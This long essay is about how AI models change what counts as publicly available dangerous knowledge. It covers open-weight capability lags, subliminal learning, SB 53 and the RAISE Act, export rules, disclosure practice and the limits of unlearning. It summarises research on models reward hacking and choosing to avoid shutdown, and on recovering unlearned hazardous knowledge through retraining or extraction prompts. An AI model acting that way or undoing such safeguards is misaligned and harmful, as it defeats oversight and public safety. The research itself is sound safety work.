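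The modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. It also scored lower than o3 on every cybersecurity test they shared. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss.

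The main exception was a test that OpenAI built from laboratory procedures that could not be found online. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used, added a mistake to each and asked the models what had gone wrong. Both the released model and the modified one did significantly better on this test than the other open-weight models. OpenAI's comparison was therefore least reassuring on this test, which depended less than the others on finding published instructions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

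The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers modified their own model but not its rivals. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, since they did not, for example, retrain it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. The biology comparison with o3 is also less relevant to what was public than it looks, because it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and was not available to the public. The researchers used that version to approximate what a skilled attacker might extract from the ordinary one.

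### How far open-weight models trail

Since then, open-weight models have improved a great deal, though they still trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

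The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The same page gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, so the wider gap is not limited to cybersecurity.

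These estimates have several weaknesses. The British institute did not tune its test set-up to get the most out of open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. *How far behind are open models?* also points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been lucky. If a benchmark covers twenty closed models and five open ones, the closed group has more chances of an early lucky pass, which makes the lag look longer.

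It is also unclear which date a lag applies to. The closed model o1-preview reached a certain score in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 matched it 4.3 months later. How long that one capability stayed closed doesn't establish how long the newest closed model's capabilities will, because developers have no obligation to release a matching open-weight model on schedule, or at all.

An average can also hide a wide gap in the capability that matters most. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but fell far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block those tasks, so whatever offensive capability it has is fully public. Until an open-weight model matches the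 American models, their additional offensive capability is available only through their developers, who can refuse to provide it.

Even a short lag between closed and downloadable models can be useful. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, six months may be enough for many companies to fix their products before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A developer that releases its weights early because others will soon catch up leaves those companies less time.

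### Traits that published outputs don't visibly contain

The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's uneven performance. Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. People can therefore use published outputs to copy some of the teacher's abilities, as well as read them for information.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up traits from a teacher model's outputs that no reader could see in them. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than before the training.

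The teacher passed its owl preference to the student when both came from the same base model, the trained model from which developers make specialised versions. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both weights start at zero, the model answers a number question with a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Making the teacher like owls raises b to 1, which also changes its answer from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and learns to answer 1. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls. If another model's liking for owls depended on a third weight that had no effect on numbers, training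 that model to answer 1 would not change its liking for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for larger models. Let Δ be the small change to the teacher's weights, J a table of how much each output changes with each weight, and η the size of a training step. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its first step changes its weights by approximately ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

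Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher. The proof covers only small changes and does not establish how much of any particular trait will pass on.

Later experiments suggest that the teacher and student don't always need to share a starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from them in starting weights, training data, size or design. Some preference for an animal passed on in every case, but usually much less than when both came from the same model. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group. In those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the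 starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students exceeded the comparison group and the typical rise was 0.8 points, although it was 61 points in one run.

Tang and colleagues used small models and tested only simple preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a trait can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Such answers may contain ordinary clues to the trait that a filter misses, so transfer through them is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than transfer through lists of numbers would be.

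Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. It also often disappeared when they changed the standard instructions that precede each conversation. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

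A liking for owls is harmless, and nobody appears to have shown that a dangerous fact can pass between models in this way. But Dubiński and colleagues found that skills can. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated requests, and removed anything about spelling or counting letters. A student trained on the 11,000 remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In a second experiment, they trained a teacher to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function that the student could not have seen before. The student learned part of this skill only when the researchers gave it the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function.

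Shared chats and published datasets usually contain only text, so these results suggest that training on them could more easily strengthen a skill the student model already has than teach it a new one. Researchers can't tell what a set of outputs can transmit by reading it. They have to train a student on it and compare the result with a student trained on an unmodified model's outputs, and they will detect only the traits they test for.

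### Accounts of AI misbehaviour

Models can also learn from what people write about them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing it as intended, for instance by rewriting the test that checks the work. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but included no examples of it. Afterwards the models did more reward hacking or less, depending on what the documents said. Ordinary post-training removed the most serious effects, and Anthropic called the work preliminary.

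A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, concluded that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those failures more likely. If so, a safety report could be an information hazard even if it contained no technical secrets.

A larger experiment gives this worry only limited support. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them situations with two possible actions, one of which served the AI at people's expense, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write some of the questions from articles about AI risk and the rest from textbooks. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, but none were based on the textbook questions. Before post-training, the models chose the harmful action this often:

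| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad behaviour raised the figure by only 6 points, and only on the questions they resembled. This took an average of 2,780 documents per question, far more than a published safety report would normally add. After post-training, the model trained on the stories chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But the harmful effect survived post-training in some versions where the researchers added the stories late in training.

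Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI influences models. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training data, including science fiction and much neutral text, so the result does not show that accounts of misbehaviour were responsible. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Tice and colleagues' results support adding good examples to training data more strongly than they support keeping safety research private. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what companies say about their models.

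### How the public baseline moves

OpenAI's researchers warned that judging open-weight models only by what each one adds could let a series of small increases reach a dangerous level. Comparing each new chatbot only with its predecessor creates the same problem, but with open-weight models the increases can come from rival developers. If two companies took turns releasing models, and each model scored 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability, ten releases would raise the public level by 40 points, even though each company could truthfully say that its model added little.

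An open-weight developer can argue that a closed model already offers a capability, as OpenAI did in part when it compared gpt-oss with o3. The closed model's developer can then argue that strict safeguards would achieve little because open-weight models will match it within months. Each company would then be using the other's release to excuse its own, although the capability wasn't available until the two of them built it.

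Information can circulate in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot works out something that nobody has published, a user shares the chat, and a blogger repeats the claim. A second company's crawler collects the blog post, and its model learns the claim. When that model gives the same answer, the company can point to the blog as a public source. An encyclopedia article that cites the blog would look like a second source, but the blog post, the article and the second model's answer all come from the same chat. Investigators should therefore trace each source to its origin and count sources with the same origin as one. Tracing becomes harder as people reword the claim and delete earlier pages, which is a good reason to preserve dated copies of the web.

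A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI compares against for biology, doesn't shift as new models are released. An absolute limit doesn't either, as long as it isn't defined by what is currently available. Developers could also add up the effects of all open-weight releases over several years, including their competitors', before deciding whether to release another model. They can use any of these methods and still acknowledge that earlier models exist.

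Once thousands of pages explain a piece of information, refusing to provide it does as little good as refusing to repeat a textbook, even if a model first made the information public or wrote the pages. A company deciding what its chatbot should answer today therefore needs to know what people can get now. But a company that wants to show that AI did not make the information public needs a source that doesn't depend on a model. California's law on advanced models makes a similar distinction by excluding foundation models as sources.

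## How do laws decide what is already public?

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a model.

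A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

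SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information in a model's answers if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than ...". When the exclusion applies, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess the risk, mention it in its published summary, or report the resulting harm as a catastrophic risk that has come true. But SB 53 doesn't ban any answers, and its definitions apply only to the duties it creates. The exclusion would therefore not protect OpenAI from the lawsuit over the Florida State shooting.

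### The exclusion phrase by phrase

The law defines "frontier model" and "foundation model" but none of the exclusion's other important terms, and no court appears to have interpreted them yet.

"Information" clearly includes a recipe or a diagram, but it may not include all the help a chatbot can give. If a chatbot diagnoses a failed experiment, the diagnosis is information, but the risk comes largely from the model's ability to produce it. The word fits an agent's actions even less well. If an agent uses a published technique to break into a power company's network, its developer could hardly avoid SB 53 by showing that the technique was already public.

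The word "otherwise" means the public source must be something other than the model's own answer, but the law doesn't specify when that source must exist. A developer assesses a model before release, while an incident may happen a year later. If someone publishes the information in between, the same answer could count as a catastrophic risk at release but not when the harm occurs.

The next words, "publicly accessible", could mean only that the information is published, or also that people could realistically find it. They might cover a journal with an expensive subscription, a thesis in one foreign library or a stolen document on an obscure forum. The law doesn't specify who must be able to find the source, so a developer could argue that a source was accessible even if the developer's own experts took weeks to find it.

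The words "in a substantially similar form" suggest that arrangement matters as well as content, since the legislature could otherwise have left them out. On that reading, a dozen papers with one step each are not similar to a plan with all twelve steps. But the law doesn't settle how much the form may change. A faithful translation probably counts as similar, while a beginner's version of a specialist protocol, with its errors corrected, may not. Copyright cases that use "substantially similar" are a poor guide here, because copyright protects the way an author expresses facts rather than the facts themselves.

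"A source" is singular, which suggests that one document must contain the whole answer, just as a patent examiner must find the whole invention in one document to show that it isn't new. But California's legal codes have a general rule that the singular includes the plural, which weakens this argument.

A "foundation model" is any AI model that was trained on broad data, is designed for general output and can adapt to many tasks. The definition covers rival chatbots and, because it sets no minimum size, small open-weight models, so neither can serve as a public source. A program trained only to design one class of molecule might not meet the definition, and its output might then count as public. The law also doesn't address an answer that someone has copied from a chatbot onto a website, which is not itself a foundation model.

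The legislative record gives some support to a narrow reading of the exclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the exclusion among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. It also explains why the bill covers expert-level help with weapons. A search engine might point someone towards information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesise the information and guide the user. It would be odd for the bill to treat synthesis as part of the danger and then exempt it. But the committee's example was a previously unknown pathogen, which would not be public on any reading, so it doesn't settle the case of a known one.

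### Who would have to prove it

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum. But the law doesn't specify who has to prove whether information was public.

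California courts usually expect a party that relies on an exception to prove it, so a developer that relies on the exclusion would probably have to produce the public source. The developer could argue that the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state must prove that no public source exists, which is nearly impossible. In federal freedom of information cases, as in California, the party that relies on a public source usually has to identify it. An appeals court held in *Davis v. Department of Justice* (1992) that someone who claims that withheld material is already public must first point to it, because otherwise the government might have to carry out a limitless search.

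This question would come up only after a dispute reached court. Before that, the developer decides for itself whether the exclusion applies, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly require it to tell anyone that it has relied on the exclusion. A separate rule forbids the developer to make misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. But the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that searched carefully and misjudged what it found would probably not violate it.

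Employees who disagree with the developer's decision have some protection. An employee responsible for assessing these risks can report a specific and substantial danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk. She would not have to prove that the information was not in the public literature. The burden of proof that the law puts on the developer in whistleblower cases concerns whether it retaliated against the employee.

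### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its exclusion for public information would therefore have helped decide whether a company could release a model.

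The exclusion in AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". A commenter in *My takes on SB 1047*, an online discussion, pointed out that a developer could therefore be liable for information that was public but not accessible to an ordinary person. The test depended more on whether an ordinary person could get the information than on whether anyone had published it, and it did not require that person to know or understand the information.

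Under SB 1047, information could also have counted as public if people could get it from another AI model, such as a chatbot that was cheaper to train. The bill ruled out only "covered" models and their derivatives as sources, and most covered models would have cost more than $100 million to train. In *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, another online discussion, a commenter argued similarly that the bill would not apply to fake images, partly because existing models could already make them.

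New York's RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information when the legislature passed it in June 2025 (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Instead, it made a developer responsible for harm another person did with its model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have cited public sources to argue that its model was not a substantial factor, but the existence of a source would not have settled the question.

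Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and its sponsor agreed on a compromise that adopted much of the California text. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

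Gluck describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical but shortens the exclusion to information accessible from "another source". Under that wording, a developer could cite a rival's chatbot as the source. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has the same wording as California's, which rules out foundation models as the other source.

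| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information | An ordinary person, reasonably | Not stated |
| How closely the source must match | Not stated | Substantially similar form |
| Models that cannot be sources | Covered models and their derivatives | All foundation models |

The two current laws may still develop differently. Gluck notes that New York's regulators can make rules about how the state's act works, which might let them clarify the exclusion. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Each year it must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the exclusion.

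### How developers treat the exclusion

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53, adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk by reference. Its description of the risks it covers repeats the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion but not the exclusion. The framework uses public information mainly to sort risks into tiers.

These tiers depend partly on how hard the information is to get. The lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons includes a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains". The next tier includes a model that helps accurately with troubleshooting and provides information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. By this standard, OpenAI could treat a model as dangerous even if SB 53 excluded the information the model gave. The tiers do not show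 whether OpenAI has ever relied on the exclusion.

Anthropic also has a framework for SB 53. The post announcing it describes the risks the framework covers and how the company assesses them, but doesn't mention the exclusion. In later proposals for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's definition. If Congress copied California's definition in full, the exclusion would become federal law.

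### Information released for export

US export rules define public information much more precisely. The Commerce Department controls exports of "technology", meaning information needed to develop, make or use certain products. Its rules generally don't apply to unclassified technology that is "published", which means it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The rules list ways to publish information, including subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A paywalled journal therefore counts as published, but it is unclear whether it counts as public under SB 53.

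An engineer who needs a licence to email a technical drawing to a customer abroad may no longer need one once the drawing is on a public website. Export control is meant to keep information from particular people, and it can do little once everyone has access, even though many more foreigners can then read the drawing.

Even so, officials have sometimes released information in one form and controlled it in another. In 1994, the State Department, which has separate rules for military goods, let anyone export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed code for encryption programs. It still required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. In 2020, the Commerce Department similarly kept control of certain files for gun parts posted online if they were ready to load into a machine that could make the part. A person can type code from a book or make a part from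 a drawing, but a ready-made file saves the work. A chatbot that turns a difficult paper into instructions for a beginner may save work too, which is a reason to give weight to the word "form" in SB 53.

The Commerce Department has also treated openly published model weights as published information. A rule it issued in January 2025 required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The department announced in May, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, that it would rescind the rule.

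An open-weight model can therefore count as public under export rules but not as a public source under SB 53. The difference makes sense because an export licence can't keep weights from foreigners who can already download them, while SB 53 prevents AI companies from excusing their own models by pointing to one another's.

### Information that stays controlled after publication

Under the Atomic Energy Act, publishing information does not by itself end the government's control over it. The Act's category of Restricted Data includes information about nuclear weapons, about making plutonium and enriched uranium, and about using them to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government decides that publishing it would not pose an undue risk to national defence and security. Judge Warren took a similar view in the *Progressive* case when he held that the Los Alamos reports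 were not in the public domain.

Under Department of Energy regulations, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, and people with authorised access may not confirm whether published information is accurate. If a disclosure is credible enough, the department considers declassifying the information. These rules help keep officials from revealing which of many published guesses is right, but they also mean that outsiders cannot tell from a library search whether information is still classified. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

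The government also has a rule for public facts that reveal a secret when combined. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items don't reveal separately. The compilation must also meet the usual standards for classification. For example, a base's food orders, bus timetable and job advertisements might each be harmless, but together they might reveal how many people work on a secret project.

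This rule applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it wouldn't let officials classify a private user's chatbot answer just because the answer combined public papers. But it does account for combinations that reveal something their parts do not. Under SB 53, whether such a combination counts as already public depends on how the word "form" is interpreted.

### Three invented outputs

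Suppose a frontier model gives three answers, each creating a foreseeable and material risk of helping someone build a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

If a model's answer repeats a passage from a textbook that any bookshop can order, the exclusion clearly covers it, even if the user would never have thought to look there. If the user then asks for help with a problem the book doesn't discuss, the model's advice is a separate output and needs its own source.

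Another answer might be a plan assembled from a dozen papers. A developer could cite a paper for every step and argue that all the information was public. The attorney general could reply that no paper contains the order of the steps or explains how they fit together, so the plan isn't public in a similar form. The attorney general's reading seems better because it gives the word "form" some effect and fits the committee's concern about synthesis. But that conclusion becomes much less certain if a review article already describes ten of the twelve steps in order, because SB 53 provides no way to decide whether the last two make a substantial difference.

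The remaining answer is a design that has appeared only in the outputs of an open-weight chatbot. If people can get it only by running that model, the exclusion clearly doesn't apply, even though anyone can download the model. If a website also has the design, the developer could call that a separate source. The attorney general could reply that the design still came from a foundation model, and that a company could otherwise get around the law by citing a copied chat. If a biologist tests the design and publishes the results in a journal, the developer has a much stronger case, because the article reports independent work.

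Export rules would treat the website more simply. If the design was unclassified and freely available there, it would generally count as published, whether a person or a model produced it.

### The case for the exclusion

If a publisher may legally sell a textbook, free speech is a good argument against making an AI company treat a passage from it as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 wouldn't make the company refuse questions about the passage, but the duty to assess and report the risk could encourage it to. Scientists would then lose useful answers, but attackers could still read the book. Developers would also have to write about many ordinary facts, which could make the serious risks in their reports harder to notice.

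Another reason for the exclusion is fairness to developers, who shouldn't have to answer for a danger that would be just as great without their models. California's working group on frontier models recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, measured against earlier technologies such as search engines. For copied text, the exclusion is a simple way to apply that advice, since finding a matching source is much easier than running an uplift trial.

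The exclusion doesn't let a company cite another company's chatbot, and it offers little help when a model carries out an attack itself. If courts require the source to contain the whole answer, arranged in much the same way, the exclusion will cover little more than copying and close paraphrase.

### The case against it

If courts accept a separate source for each statement, the exclusion could exempt much of the help that makes chatbots useful. A model could choose the right papers, put their methods in order and explain them to a beginner without stating any new facts. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices did much better on biology problems with language models than with the internet alone, although the trial did not test whether every useful answer had a published source.

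Even under a narrow reading, a complete protocol in an obscure journal counts as public in a similar form, although a novice might never have found it or known that it was correct. SB 1047's "ordinary person" test dealt with part of this problem, but people could argue about who is ordinary and how long such a person would search. The test also didn't require that the person be able to understand what she found.

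The exclusion can also keep regulators from learning about such cases. If someone used a chatbot's explanation of published papers in an attack, the developer could decide that it had no duty to report the incident because the information was already public. The state might then never see the chat logs that would show how much the explanation had helped.

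## Which disclosure rules work for knowledge spread through a model?

SB 53 uses what is public to decide what a developer must assess and report. Someone who finds a danger has a different decision to make: whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The rules that guide this decision, known as disclosure rules, mostly come from fields where the danger is in a document or a program. They work best under four conditions:

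1. Someone can identify the dangerous item.
2. Someone holds it and can decide whether to release it.
3. Someone can fix the problem.
4. There is time to act before release.

### Reporting a software flaw

Software flaws usually meet all four conditions. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can point to the faulty code, may be the only person who knows about it, and can ask the browser's maker to fix it. She usually follows a practice called coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and giving it time to prepare an update. Deadlines stop makers from ignoring reports. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to makers, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before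 publishing the technical details, so that people can install the update.

The disclosure deadline depends partly on who already knows about the flaw. Project Zero shortens it to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then does little except keep users from protecting themselves. But researchers still report flaws in open-source programs privately, even though anyone can read the code that contains them. They would have no reason to do this if information were harmless whenever published text implied it.

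A software fix can reveal the flaw, since attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Developers release fixes anyway because the update also protects everyone who installs it. Nobody can send out a similar update to protect people from a biological virus.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work.

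Kawaoka objected in *Nature* the next month that enough information was already public for someone to make such a virus. He argued that leaving out the details would hamper scientists without stopping attackers. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because scientists and health officials who monitor flu would need the missing details and the participants saw no way to set up a system for sharing them quickly.

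The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year, Fouchier's only after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for the manuscript.

Kawaoka used the same defence as the AI companies, but it did not settle the matter. The board reversed its advice between December and March, although the public literature can hardly have changed much in that time. The revisions, the researchers' clarifications and the value of the work for monitoring flu probably mattered more. The board at least had two manuscripts to read and two journals that could delay publication, but its review began only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had spoken about his.

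### The missing conditions

An AI model meets fewer of these conditions, especially if its weights are open:

| | Identifiable item | Who holds it | Possible fix | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Faulty code | The finder, then the maker | An update | Usually weeks or months |
| Bird flu papers | Two manuscripts | Authors and journals | None, only preparation | Yes, but after a conference talk |
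| Closed model | Single answers | The developer | Filters, refusals or retraining | Yes, with some control afterwards |
| Open-weight model | Single answers | Anyone with a copy | None for existing copies | Yes, with no control afterwards |

An investigator can identify a dangerous answer, but the knowledge behind it may not be in any single document. Nobody can list all the knowledge in a model, because there is no limit to the questions people could ask. Developers also train on much of the same public text, so a problem in one company's model may well exist in others, in which case telling that company alone is not enough.

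*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example. The image model CommonCanvas learned only from pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because the pictures included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. If a court ordered the developer to hand over or delete the picture that taught the model to draw Mickey, the developer could not comply, because no single picture did.

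### Making a model forget

The obvious fix for unwanted knowledge in a model is unlearning, which means training the model to lose that knowledge. Much of the early interest in unlearning came from the European Union's data protection law, which since 2018 has given people a right to have their personal data erased.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's answers. A developer can remove a document's influence by deleting the document and retraining from scratch, but this is often too expensive. It also may not work if other documents imply the same information, as a high school chemistry course implies the formulas of some toxic molecules.

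Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress information. A simple one continues training with this loss:

loss = −L(text to forget) + α × L(text to keep)

Training reduces the total loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the first text and stays good at predicting the second. α sets how strongly training preserves the model's ability to predict the second text. The unwanted facts don't have to leave the weights, because a small change that stops the model from using them would reduce the loss just as well.

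*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests which of these happens, starting from a strict definition of losing a fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should differ only by random variation from those of a model that had learned the date as 1949 and then lost that.

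They tested this with sets of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model the fifth group, so any success there had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

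on the fifth group, after giving both models the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in its main training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried. This applied to versions of the methods that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options. The unlearned model would then score about 53%, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. If we count only the score above 25%, about 79% of the knowledge survived, which is still far too much for a developer to say that the information is gone.

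Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues, which found that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested prevented a model from relearning what it had lost. Relearning is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's test, since the model may be learning the material afresh. But the difference hardly matters for open weights, because any user can reverse unlearning with a little further training, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out.

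### What unlearning costs

People can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without retraining the model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. The model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 69% to between 25% and 33%, where guessing gives 25%. Prompts designed to draw out the lost knowledge raised accuracy back to between 49% and 62% for four of the methods.

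The fifth method, RMU, held at 28%, but it also damaged the model's harmless knowledge. The original model correctly answered all 100 safe questions about closely related biology, written by GPT-5.2, while the RMU version correctly answered 26%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 60% to 40%. No human expert checked the biology questions, although one checked a similar set on cybersecurity, so the exact figures for biology are uncertain. RMU was also one of the methods that Deeb and Roger largely reversed by retraining, though their version had done much less damage to other knowledge.

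A wrong answer may still contain hazardous detail. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) gave unlearned models WMDP's biology questions without the multiple-choice options. The models rarely refused and mostly answered incorrectly. Yet at least one of three AI judges found practical hazardous detail in 14 to 17% of the answers, compared with 45% before unlearning. These percentages may be too high because one judge was enough to flag an answer.

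Lee and colleagues propose keeping hazardous knowledge in the model. During training, they put a special marker before hazardous sentences and answers, and trained the model to refuse hazardous questions when the marker was absent. The company that serves the model to users never adds the marker. The model refused 88% of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30% of the questions on ordinary virology, compared with 48% for a model trained only to refuse. The method depends on the company keeping the weights private, because they still contain the hazardous knowledge.

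Safeguards seem to last longer when developers apply them earlier. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering out documents about a subject and also suppressing the subject during a model's main training made the knowledge much harder to restore than filtering alone or unlearning afterwards. The largest models in the study had 1 billion weights, and medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, so the result may not hold for leading models. A developer using this method would also have to decide what counts as dangerous before it had a model to test.

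### Controlling data before anyone trains on it

When one developer filters its training data, the documents it removes stay on the web. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that people have fine-tuned open biological models on data that the models' developers left out. For example, researchers improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses by training it on viral sequences that its developers had excluded.

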